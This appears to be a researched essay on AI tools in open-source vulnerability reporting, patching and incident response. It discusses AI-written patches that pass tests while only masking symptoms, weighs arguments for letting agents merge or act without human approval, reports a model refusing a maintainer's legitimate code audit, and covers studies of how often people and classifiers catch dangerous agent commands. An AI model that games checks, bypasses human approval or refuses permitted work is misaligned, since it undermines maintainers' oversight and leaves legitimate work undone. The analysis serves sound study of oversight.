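To check a proposed fix, a tool applies it to a copy of the code, builds the program, runs the reproducer again and runs the project's existing tests. If the patch passes, the known trigger no longer works and the patch has broken nothing the tests cover. Maintainers don't need to see the many bad patches that fail these checks.

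Zhang and colleagues measured how many bad patches pass automatic checks. They gave two AI coding agents the 63 flaws planted by the contest's organisers, each with an input that triggered it and the resulting crash report. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Across three runs on each flaw, 110 patches passed every check. Two reviewers examined these by hand and found that 20 of one agent's 53 patches (37.7%) and 26 of the other's 57 (45.6%) were wrong.

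Some of these patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. For example, the agents stopped an infinite loop by capping the number of repetitions. Others closed one route to the flaw but missed another. One patch stopped an attack that used links inside an archive file, but it also rewrote harmless links during unpacking. It passed because no test covered that behaviour. Another fixed the original bug by removing a line that released memory, which caused a memory leak.

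The manual check took two person-weeks, or about 44 minutes per patch if a week is 40 hours. The reviewers' time would have cost about $5,800 at the $72 an hour that Contrast Security assumed, compared with $341 in model fees for the whole experiment.

Newer models probably write better patches, and extra checks can catch more of the bad ones. The contest's more accurate systems tested each patch against several triggering inputs, ran the patched program on random inputs for a few minutes, or had a model criticise the patch. But when roughly four in ten passing patches are wrong, as in this experiment, a maintainer has to read all of them.

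### What 120,918 bug reports show

The checks above work on evidence that a reporter or a tool has already produced. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, studied which kinds of AI-produced evidence are associated with reports that maintainers accept. They collected 120,918 bug reports that people had opened between January 2024 and September 2026 for the Linux kernel and 100 other open-source projects, picked at random from 376 popular ones on GitHub. A language model labelled each report and the maintainers' replies, a second model repeated the work, and three people settled the disagreements.

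The share of the reports that involved AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The real share is probably higher, because the count includes only reports where someone mentioned or suspected AI. Most of the people who filed these reports had run into a problem themselves and used AI to help explain it. Reports of bugs that an AI had discovered were rare, but they rose from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026.

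For the 68,773 reports on which maintainers had reached a clear verdict, Liu and colleagues estimated how each use of AI changed the odds of acceptance (the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection). They allowed for differences in project, quarter, how the bug was found and how complete the report was. Using AI to reproduce the bug multiplied the odds by 2.25, and using it to diagnose the cause multiplied them by 1.42. Using it to write the report made no clear difference.

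If 60% of comparable reports are valid, the odds are 1.5. For a report with a reproduction, multiplying those odds by 2.25 gives 3.4, or a 77% chance of acceptance. For a report with a diagnosis, the chance would be 68%. The reproduction estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 87%. It also does not show that the AI caused the improvement, since people who reproduce a bug may be more careful reporters anyway.

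AI-generated reproducers were less reliable than others. Maintainers rejected eight of the 34 (23.53%), compared with 5.14% of the rest. The sample is small, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Running each reproducer before a maintainer sees it should remove many of the bad ones.

This study gives less support to the hope that better-prepared reports mean less work. In the first 30 days, reports that people prepared with AI's help each led to 0.46 more maintainer actions, such as testing, reading code and asking questions, than comparable reports did. Maintainers asked for more information even though these reports left out less. One reason may be that they had to work out what the reporter had observed and what the AI had guessed.

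Reports of AI-discovered bugs had the opposite problem. Maintainers took 0.93 fewer actions on each, often because they ignored the reports, which saved time only by leaving them unreviewed. Of the 160 such reports that closed within 90 days, 71 had neither a verdict nor a comment.

Some maintainers already use AI, mostly to investigate code and recommend fixes. It assisted with 0.07% of maintainers' replies in 2024 and 3.4% in the first nine months of 2026. Five projects accounted for nearly two-thirds of the AI-assisted replies in 2026, so the practice is not yet widespread.

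Liu and colleagues also tested their own advice by submitting 53 reports of bugs that AI had found by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs until one makes it misbehave. Each report named the affected component and version and included the smallest input that triggered the bug. The submitters reran every reproducer on the latest version, and their colleagues checked that the test used the software properly. The submitters also disclosed the use of AI and answered the maintainers' questions themselves.

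Maintainers accepted 37 of the 53 reports, rejected two and had not clearly decided the other 14. The researchers compare this 70% acceptance rate with 26% for AI-discovered bugs in their main dataset. A fairer comparison excludes undecided reports and gives 95% against 68%. Even that gap partly reflects how the bugs were found, because fuzzing provides an input that triggers the bug, while about half of the AI-discovered bugs in the dataset came from reading source code.

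The result also depended on the researchers' colleagues, who did the checking that maintainers would otherwise have done, so the work moved from the project to the reporter. This is less certain to work for vulnerabilities, because the study used public bug reports of every kind and could not include private ones.

### Requiring proof from the reporter

A project can require reporters to take on that work. In May 2026, GitHub began requiring a working proof of concept with every vulnerability report about its own products, according to Help Net Security. The proof must show what an attacker could do and what harm would follow. Reporters must also validate findings they made with AI. GitHub publishes a list of problems it does not accept, and anyone who reports one risks losing reputation on HackerOne.

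In the earlier bounty calculation, the rule raises *c*, the cost of producing a report that might earn a reward. The increase is largest for people who have found nothing, since they can't produce a proof that works. For people with real findings, the cost is lower than it used to be, because AI can now write much of the proof.

The rule can also keep out real flaws. Ni and colleagues' tool failed to build an exploit for nearly half of the exploitable packages, so a reporter who relied on it would have had nothing to send for those packages. The HTTP/2 flaw in curl came with a reproducer but is hard to exploit. If curl had insisted on an exploit that ran an attacker's code, the report of its most serious flaw in years might have been delayed while someone tried to build one.

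For this reason, a reproducer seems a better minimum requirement for a project like curl than a full exploit. It can still be checked automatically, and it requires less from the reporter. GitHub can be stricter because it knows how its own service runs, and reporters can often demonstrate an attack directly on that service.

### Drafted fixes in the AI Cyber Challenge

The same approach extends to repairs, where a tool writes and tests a patch and a person decides whether to use it. DARPA's final in August 2025 remains one of the largest trials of such tools. Seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 53 tasks, each based on a real open-source project such as curl. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most written by hand so that the models could not have seen them before.

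DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems in the competition's final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. DARPA describes the final's 68% patching rate as a share of the flaws identified, but it is the share of all 63 flaws. The systems patched 80% of the flaws they found.

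A patch earned three to six points, depending on how early the team submitted it, while an input that triggered a flaw earned one or two. The organisers tested each patch against the triggering inputs from every team, a stricter test than using a single reproducer. The patch also had to preserve the program's functions. The contest did not check more deeply whether patches were correct, and Zhang and colleagues list such a check among the things a future contest should add.

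Penalties for wrong submissions were mild. A team with half its submissions wrong lost 6% of its points for that task. A maintainer with the same submissions would spend a large share of the review time on patches that don't work. The final scores and the accuracy of the patches were therefore quite different things:

| Team | Final score | Share of patches correct |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 83.8% |
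| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 31.7% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 100% |

Theori won $1.5 million for third place, though two thirds of its system's patches were wrong. Most of the wrong patches came in bursts on one or two tasks. Shellphish's system might have been more useful to a volunteer project, because it submitted fewer good patches but no bad ones for the maintainers to waste time on.

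DARPA's best-known figure from the final is a cost of about $152 per task, which it compares with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including a verdict on a scanner's warning, and gives the total spending as $359,000. Dividing that by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 each. This overstates what one system would cost, because seven were working on the same flaws, but it is closer to what a project would want to know than the cost per task. Neither figure includes the time a maintainer spends reading the patch.

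The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these flaws and 11 patches for them, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 patches. The teams have released their systems as open-source software, and Fuzzing Brain's system has since found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, according to daily.dev. But a small project may struggle to run one of these systems, since each had a budget in the final of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

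### CodeMender and Codex Security

Google offers a version that projects don't have to run themselves. Its CodeMender agent looks for the cause of a flaw, writes a patch and tests it. When it launched the agent, Google DeepMind (2025) said people would see only patches that fix the cause, break nothing and match the project's style. In about its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects under human supervision, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*.

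*From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes how Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects, in July 2026. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory error in a C or C++ program, CodeMender receives the crash details and drafts a patch. The system tests the patch in isolation to see whether it builds, stops the crash and passes the project's tests. It then attaches the patch to the report, and the maintainers decide what to do with it. Projects can opt out, and Google sends no patches to those that restrict AI code.

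This setup avoids several of the problems described above. Every report starts from a crash that OSS-Fuzz has already reproduced, so invented bugs are almost impossible. The flaws are all of a familiar kind, and each comes with an input for testing the patch.

However, Google's engineers also read each patch before a maintainer sees it, which Kilian and Ingram call a temporary measure for the trial period. Google evidently did not think the automatic tests were enough on their own, and maintainers can't judge those tests fairly until the engineers stop reading the patches first. Kilian and Ingram don't say how many patches maintainers have accepted or how long each one took to review, so readers can't tell whether the service saves time.

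OpenAI's Codex Security works similarly. It scans a project's code, tries to trigger suspected flaws in an isolated environment and proposes patches for people to review. But its list of findings for curl was empty shortly before Aisle's scan and the discovery of the HTTP/2 flaw. An empty list means only that one tool has nothing left to report, so a maintainer can't conclude from it that the code is safe or that the next report is probably wrong.

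### What no test contains

The strongest objection to this is that a bug is a vulnerability only if it breaks a promise the project made about security, and a test cannot determine what the project promised. A reproducer can show that a program crashes, leaks a file path or runs a command, but whether that harms anyone depends on who can trigger it, how people use the program and what its developers said it would withstand.

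*From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes two HackerOne reports with almost identical demonstrations. Both showed that another site could load a web page inside an invisible frame, which lets an attacker trick visitors into clicking on it. An automatic test would have returned the same result for both, but Palo Alto Software fixed the problem, while Kubernetes closed its report because a click on the page changed nothing sensitive.

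Liu and colleagues' figures suggest that such cases are common. A reproducer will run reliably even if the behaviour it shows is intended, and maintainers gave intended behaviour as the reason for rejecting 25% of the AI-involved reports they judged invalid. They rejected 23% because the problem was outside the project's scope, though some reports may fall into both groups.

The same gap affects patches. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the agents confused a network packet's claimed length with the length the program had verified. Someone who knew the project would have known which to trust, but the tests did not cover this. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a similar conclusion about AI-written code in general from six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computing professionals. They say the code's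 quality may improve, but a person still has to assess the added volume.

If this is right, automated checks will do the easy part of the work and leave the hard part to people, as they would have with OSS Scanner's reports on curl.

### Writing the judgment down

Supporters can reply that much of this context is missing from the tests only because nobody has written it down. For example, a maintainer may apply an unwritten rule by repeatedly rejecting reports that assume the attacker already controls the machine. If the project publishes that rule in a threat model, a tool can apply it to later reports.

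Zheng and colleagues tested something close to this by asking GPT-5 to judge HackerOne reports as valid or invalid, using a collection of 9,942 whose outcomes were known. GPT-5 was right 82% of the time, whereas accepting every report would have been right 86% of the time, and it caught only 28% of the invalid reports.

The researchers then wrote out why reviewers reject reports about information leaks, the most common type in the collection. For each new report of this type, they gave GPT-5 up to three similar past reports, with the reason for rejection where there was one. It then caught 86% of the invalid reports of this type, up from 29%, and accepted slightly more of the valid ones. Giving it only a list of the systems that each company's programme covers, without the reviewers' reasoning or past examples, helped far less and made it reject more valid reports.

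That is a large improvement, but 41% of the reports that the improved version rejected were valid. Letting it close reports would be reckless, but it could still sort them. Suppose it performed equally well on 100 reports to a project that confirms 15% of them. It would mark about 74 as probably invalid, and one or two of those would be real vulnerabilities. Maintainers could read the other 26 first and look through the 74 when they had time. These rates come from one kind of flaw, on a platform where most published reports were valid, so a project would have to test the method on its own past verdicts. curl's published reports would allow such a test.

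Narrower rules also help, by making the question easier. For example, curl treats a report as an ordinary bug if a malicious server can only crash the program. A tool could apply that rule by running the reproducer, checking that a crash is the only result and labeling the report accordingly. The maintainers would have made the decision once for all reports of that kind.

A careless version of that rule would have mislabelled the HTTP/2 flaw, because attacking it usually causes a crash too. The rule would need an exception for crashes that involve damaged memory, and someone who understands such flaws would have to write that exception before the report arrived. Maintainers would also need to read a sample of the reports the tool had set aside, to find exceptions they had forgotten.

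## The case for tools that act without waiting for approval

A rule that lets a tool label certain crashes as ordinary bugs takes a small decision away from the maintainer. Supporters of delegated authority would let tools make much bigger decisions, such as merging a patch or cutting an infected computer off from its network. They worry that an attack will be over before a person approves the right step.

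The argument for tools that act without waiting for approval starts from the fact that attackers automate too. Software can search code for flaws, write exploits and move through a network, which shortens the time between a flaw's discovery or disclosure and the first attack that uses it. A person needs some minimum time to notice an alert, understand it and decide. If attacks come faster than that, a defender who waits for a person to make every decision loses, even if the person always decides correctly.

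The argument for letting tools act without approval works only if attackers move faster than the person approving each action, and if the defender's delay comes from waiting for that approval. Both conditions hold for some attacks and fail for others.

### Gwern's argument against tools

The essayist Gwern Branwen makes the general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply to a proposal to keep AI safe by limiting it to giving advice. Holden Karnofsky, an early proponent of such "tool AI", gave the example of Google Maps, which shows the driver a route and lets them decide whether to take it. An "agent AI" would carry out the plan itself.

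Gwern's economic objection uses Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for half the delay in a high-speed trading system, no improvement to the software can make the whole system more than twice as fast. As the software improves, the person takes up a growing share of the remaining time, so the firm gains more by removing them. It may prefer a worse program that acts alone to a better one that has to wait for a person. Gwern also expects the people who stay to lose their skills and approve decisions without really reviewing them.

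This objection is weaker for curl than for a trading floor. After the Mythos report, most of the delay came from curl's release schedule rather than from waiting for the team's verdict. An agent authorized to publish releases could have shortened that delay, but so could a maintainer, by publishing the fix early.

Gwern's other objection is that agents also think better, because they can choose what to examine next. A medical trial that adapts to its early results can often stop sooner than one with a fixed number of patients. Similarly, a program that can run code, watch what happens and pick the next input should find more flaws than one that only reads the code. But a bounded tool can do this on an isolated machine, as CodeMender does when it tests a patch. The objection supports letting tools experiment, but it has little bearing on whether they should merge or deploy anything without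 approval.

Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose to only give advice. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does no good. A defender's agent would have to collect some of that data by making mistakes on systems that people use. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to use them will remain.

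### Calls for faster defense

Several people in security accept the argument's point about speed. In *M-Trends 2026*, Jurgen Kutscher (2026) tells organisations to "move at the speed of the attacker". Kutscher is a vice president at Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins. He advises companies to treat even a routine malware alert as a warning of a second, worse intrusion, and to remove the malware before that intrusion starts. Since a second group of attackers may take over within seconds, a company could follow this advice fully only by automating the response, though Kutscher doesn't put it that way.

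Himanshu Anand, a firewall analyst at Cloudflare, wants software makers to start fixing a critical bug when the report arrives instead of waiting for the triage meeting, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a directive that requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer the rest (CISA, 2026). Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that one reason CISA gave was AI's effect on the number of known flaws and the time available to fix them. Agencies may have as little as three days to fix the most dangerous flaws.

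Three days is still enough for a person to approve a patch. Defenders can follow both CISA's directive and Anand's advice without giving up human approval, by deciding sooner and putting the dangerous flaws first.

### Four clocks

News reports about the speed of attacks often mix up figures that measure different things. Among the best known are two from Kutscher, one from Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026), and one from the *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) by CrowdStrike, which sells computer and network security.

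| Figure | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 days (mean, 2025) | The vendor releases a patch | Attackers first use the flaw | Kutscher |
| 80 days (median, first half of 2026) | The flaw's CVE appears | Evidence of an attack emerges | Garrity |
| 29 minutes (mean, 2025) | An intruder gets into one machine | The intruder reaches a second | CrowdStrike |
| 22 seconds (median, 2025) | One criminal group gains access | Another group takes over | Kutscher |

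Defenders need a different response to each of these, and the 22 seconds is the wrong interval to cite in support of merging patches automatically.

### Attacks before a patch exists

The mean time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that, on average, attacks began before the patch came out.

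That average combines two different groups of flaws. TechRadar's *Attackers are getting worryingly good at exploiting zero-days, Google Mandiant says* reports that Mandiant studied 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023 and found that attackers had used 70% of them as zero-days, meaning before a patch was available, and 30% only afterwards. Suppose attackers used the first group an average of 20 days before the patch and the second group an average of 23 days after it. The mean for all the flaws would be about −7 days, even though defenders had an average of 23 days to install the patches for the second group.

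The number of zero-days has not risen sharply either. Google's threat researchers counted 90 in 2025, 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*).

Approving patches faster cannot prevent the first of these attacks, because there is no patch to approve. Defenders have to find the flaw before attackers do, or contain an intruder without knowing how they got in. The figure of −7 days therefore supports automatic containment much more strongly than automatic merging.

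### Attacks after a patch reveals the flaw

A patch shows attackers which lines of code were wrong, but turning that information into an exploit used to take experienced people days. Anand downloaded the changes from several security patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, and used a language model to build a working exploit in 30 minutes. Anthropic says Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*.

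Garrity's counts are a better guide to what attackers have done so far than these demonstrations of what they can do. He examined 495 flaws for which evidence of attacks first emerged in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 23% of them on or before the day the CVE appeared, down from 29% in 2025. The share for 2024 was 24%, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), so the rise in 2025 has reversed.

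The median time from CVE to evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. But the number of CVEs grew by 45% from one half-year to the next. When more of the known flaws are new, the ones attackers choose will tend to be newer too, even if attackers aren't working faster. Garrity counted about 200 flaws in the first half of 2026 that attackers used within 31 days of publication, which he describes as in line with 2024 and 2025.

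The CVE date is an imperfect starting point because it can fall weeks after the fix. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, says GitHub used to assign a CVE in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks, so he releases fixes with the number still pending (cited in Willison, 2026). If attackers used one of those flaws a week after the fix, Garrity's method would count it as an attack before publication, although users could already have installed the patch.

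Going by Garrity's percentages, attackers had used about 116 flaws by the day their CVEs appeared. If his 200 early cases include these, attackers began using roughly 84 more during the following month. For those 84, waiting a week for approval could be very damaging. For most of the other flaws that attackers eventually used, a person had weeks or months to decide, so speed is little reason to skip review for every patch.

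Garrity concludes that AI models currently help defenders more than attackers. He also warns that evidence of an attack often surfaces long after a CVE is published, so the figures for early 2026 will probably rise.

### Intruders who spread within minutes

The argument is much stronger once an attacker is inside a network. CrowdStrike uses the term "breakout time" for how long an intruder takes to get from the first machine to another. For criminal groups it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike says the average was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes.

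To see what this means for an analyst, suppose breakout times vary at random around a mean of 29 minutes, following the same kind of distribution as the queue model. If the analyst disconnects the first machine *t* minutes after the break-in, the chance that the intruder has already moved on is

1 − e^(−*t*/29).

This gives 87% for a response after an hour, 40% after 15 minutes and 3% after one minute. Even a company with an analyst on duty day and night could be too late in many cases, whereas software can disconnect a machine within seconds of an alert.

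Software that acts without approval still needs an alert before it can respond. Kutscher reports that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. A company that takes two weeks to notice an intruder gains almost nothing by removing a 15-minute approval step.

Kutscher's 22 seconds is the typical time between one criminal group's break-in and the handover to another, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the original infection, which leaves little to hand over afterwards. Better cooperation between criminals could explain most of the drop without any AI. Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and he blames most successful intrusions on human and organisational failures.

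### Why a rumour may be enough

Coordinated disclosure relies on an embargo, a period in which the people who know about a flaw keep it secret while someone prepares a fix. The embargo gives human reviewers time to work. If AI has made embargoes ineffective, reviewers have lost much of that time.

In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Anil Madhavapeddy (2026), a computer scientist at Cambridge and a core maintainer of the compiler for the programming language OCaml, describes how this happened to him. In August he received a private report of a path traversal flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web software. In a path traversal, an attacker asks a website for a file and includes instructions to move out of the public folder into private ones.

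Before studying the proposed patch, he asked his own AI agent to look for this kind of problem in the affected code. Claude Fable refused for security reasons. DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related issues, and his agent wrote a working exploit in under a minute. He then posted the fix publicly for more people to check, which normally takes a few days. About ten minutes later, his website began receiving attempted attacks of the same kind.

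He concludes that an agent needs only a rough idea of where to look. He cites an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (87%) when it had their CVE descriptions, but only one (7%) without them.

The ten-minute figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Automated scanners try path traversal on websites all the time, so some of those requests might have arrived anyway, although Madhavapeddy says they matched the exact pattern of the bug. He had also published the fix, which reveals far more than a rumour. His experiment better supports the title of his post, because the agent found problems after he told it only which code to examine and what kind of mistake to look for.

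Other embargoes have failed. Hyunwoo Kim, who found a Linux flaw known as Dirty Frag, agreed with the distributors to keep it secret for five days so they could prepare patches together. Within hours, others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours, according to The Decoder. In October, two serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, leaked during disclosure, and exploits were circulating the night before the update (Willison, 2026).

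One person quoted on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) was tempted to treat every flaw found with a language model as easy for others to find, and to stop working under embargo. The person also thought nobody should use a language model to write patches for flaws that are still secret, because the companies that run the models may train on what users type. Projects that followed this advice would have to fix their most urgent flaws without tools that could speed up the work.

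If embargoes are failing, projects have to prepare and publish fixes sooner, but they can often save time without letting an agent act alone. For example, curl's public testing exposes the fix for a HIGH flaw up to 48 hours before the release. At Anand's pace, an attacker could have an exploit ready more than 47 hours before the release. Private test systems would let curl publish the fix and the release together, with a maintainer still approving both.

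Madhavapeddy doesn't think manual triage should disappear. A reader commenting on Bruce Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) says Madhavapeddy's proposals include private development, continuous releases and "virtual patching", or blocking an attack before it reaches the faulty software.

### Authority that defenders have already delegated

Defenders have let software act without case-by-case approval for years. In these common arrangements, people decide in advance what the system may do:

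| Arrangement | What the system may do | Who sets the rule | How people undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic software updates | Install a version the vendor has released | The vendor by default, or the machine's owner | The vendor ships a correction, or the owner reinstalls the old version |
| Automatic merging of dependency updates | Accept a new version of an outside library if tests pass | The project's maintainers | They revert the change |
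| Temporary blocking rules | Refuse traffic that matches a pattern | The site's security team or its firewall provider | They delete the rule |
| Automatic isolation | Cut a suspicious machine off from the network | The company's security team | An analyst reconnects the machine |

With automatic updates, the vendor's engineers can still review every patch. Users give up only the decision about when to install it, which removes much of the delay between a fix and its installation. Madhavapeddy points to Google, which has built small, frequent updates into Chrome so that fixes reach users quickly. He can't do the same for OCaml, because its developers don't control the machines that run their software.

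Automatic merging removes a more substantial check. Bots such as Dependabot and Renovate detect new versions of a project's dependencies, the outside software it relies on, and propose updates. Maintainers can let small updates merge automatically once the project's tests pass, so new code may enter the project without anyone there having read it.

Letting a bot accept new versions automatically can let in malicious code as well as fixes. The Atlantic Council mentions two outbreaks of self-replicating malicious packages, in September 2025 and June 2026. Maintainers can reduce the danger by setting the bot to wait a few days before accepting a new version, so that someone else has time to notice a problem. They can exempt security fixes from the wait, but then they have to trust whoever labelled the release a security fix.

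A blocking rule leaves the faulty software unchanged. For the cohttp flaw, a firewall could decode each requested address and refuse any that leads outside the public folder. A person can write such a rule well before the corrected library is ready, and the firewall then applies it to every request without waiting for approval. The rule may block some legitimate traffic, but deleting it restores the site to its previous state.

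Isolation best fits the speed argument. When security software on a laptop detects behaviour typical of an attack, it blocks the laptop's connections except the one to the security team. The employee loses some working time if the alert was false. Companies can exempt machines that are too important to disconnect, such as a hospital's main server, though an intruder may do the most harm on those machines.

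### AI-written patches that nobody reads

In all four arrangements, people usually wrote the patch or chose the response beforehand. Supporters of the strongest version of the argument would let an AI system write new patches and merge or install them without a person reviewing each one.

There is little evidence of how this works in practice. Stenberg observes that some developers let agents merge unread code, but he names no project and gives no results. CodeMender and Codex Security leave merge decisions to people, and the AI Cyber Challenge tested autonomous patching only in a contest, where a wrong patch harmed no users.

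A project could treat AI-written patches the way dependency bots treat updates, and merge any that pass its tests. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with an early-2025 model, roughly four in ten AI-written patches that passed the tests were wrong. A dependency update usually comes from the library's maintainers, who have their own reasons to check it, but no maintainer has checked a patch that an agent has just written.

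### Rules approved in advance

Critics of open-ended agents can accept everything above about speed and still reject the conclusion, because people can approve actions in advance. For example, a security team can decide before an attack that any laptop showing signs of ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment, should be disconnected from the network. The software then acts within seconds during an attack, and the team has had time to consider exceptions, test the rule and plan how to reverse it.

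If this is enough, attackers' speed only changes when people give their approval. It doesn't require a system that invents its own responses.

Supporters of agents reply that old rules don't cover new attacks. Kutscher says companies can no longer rely only on fixed signs of an attack, such as known malicious addresses or files, because attackers change their infrastructure quickly and use custom malware that runs only in memory. An attacker with an AI agent could also test variations of a request until one gets past a blocking rule, then use it widely before anyone updates the rule. Gwern's point about adaptive methods applies here because a defender who learns during an attack should do better than one who follows a plan made before it began.

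This reply is convincing about detection. Kutscher recommends software that learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, such as an unusual mass download. But a company can combine flexible detection with a fixed response. The software may detect an attack nobody has seen before and still be allowed only to isolate a machine or suspend an account. The security team can decide which few actions it would accept based on an uncertain warning without having to predict the attack.

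Attackers can exploit automated responses. If they know which pattern of activity makes the software disconnect a machine, they can imitate it and shut down a company's computers without breaking into most of them. The security team can limit how many machines the software may isolate in an hour before a person has to look, but a real attack that spreads faster than that limit will get past the software.

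Fixed responses are least useful when the only good remedy is new code. A firewall can block requests that exploit the cohttp flaw because all of them pass through it and have something in common. Attacks on curl's HTTP/2 flaw would have been much harder to block, because a malicious server triggers the flaw on the user's own machine, often over an encrypted connection. Nobody could have written the patch in advance, so someone had to judge it after the report arrived.

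## Whether human approval still catches errors under heavy load

An overloaded reviewer can approve a patch without examining it properly. Human approval then delays the patch but provides little protection. People who want to keep decisions with reviewers therefore need evidence that busy reviewers still catch mistakes.

Overload doesn't always lead to careless approval. The curl maintainers rejected 40 of the 45 vulnerability claims from OSS Scanner, and when reports came in too fast in September, they let the reports wait. A company that has promised to ship more code has a reason to approve changes quickly rather than let them wait.

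### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told each engineer to use AI to merge twice as many pull requests (proposed code changes). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company attributed about 90% of them to AI.

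The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were active, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled. The company coped mainly by changing what counted as review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
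| A human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. We would expect this if people had a fixed amount of time for careful review and had to handle the extra pull requests some other way. The share of pull requests that no other person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total number of pull requests also roughly tripled, the number that no other person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

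*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of AI-written pull requests on GitHub, counts those without comments as unreviewed but warns that some may have been approved silently. A reviewer may approve a pull request without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong.

Careful review became slower. Before the surge, 90% of the pull requests that received a human review with comments were finished within about 63 hours, compared with about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its changes through this kind of review.

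### What a flat revert rate can hide

The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not claim that quality did not decline at all.

A steady merge rate is weak evidence that reviewers still catch errors, because reviewers who stop looking closely will merge bad code along with good. A revert is better evidence, since it means someone noticed a problem after the merge. But a security flaw can go unnoticed for years, as one in curl did from 2001 to 2026. If reviewers at this company missed a flaw in March 2026, data that end in April would probably not show it.

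The revert rate can also fall while the number of reverts rises, if the number of pull requests rises faster. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers made 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests as they would have without AI. That would lower the revert rate by about 22%.

Developers can also repair a bad change with a new fix instead of reverting it. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, but the researchers could not tell whether the fixes addressed old bugs or new ones from AI-written code. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were busier in general, but not with bug fixes in particular. This makes a large wave of obvious bugs unlikely, though it can't rule out subtle ones.

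The company had unlimited AI budgets and a public target, so its reviewers may have faced more pressure than most. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI. Throughout the period, people there reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. However, human comments per thousand lines of code declined, which suggests that reviewers paid less attention to each line.

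### Permission prompts

Users of coding agents approve a much larger share of what they are asked to approve than code reviewers do. Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and a later figure was 97%.

Careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If 97 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. To find out whether human approval catches errors, we need to know how often reviewers reject the unsafe commands.

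Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, the company replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

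Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated classifier, which blocked 937 of them (89%). People stopped only six of the commands that the classifier let through. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

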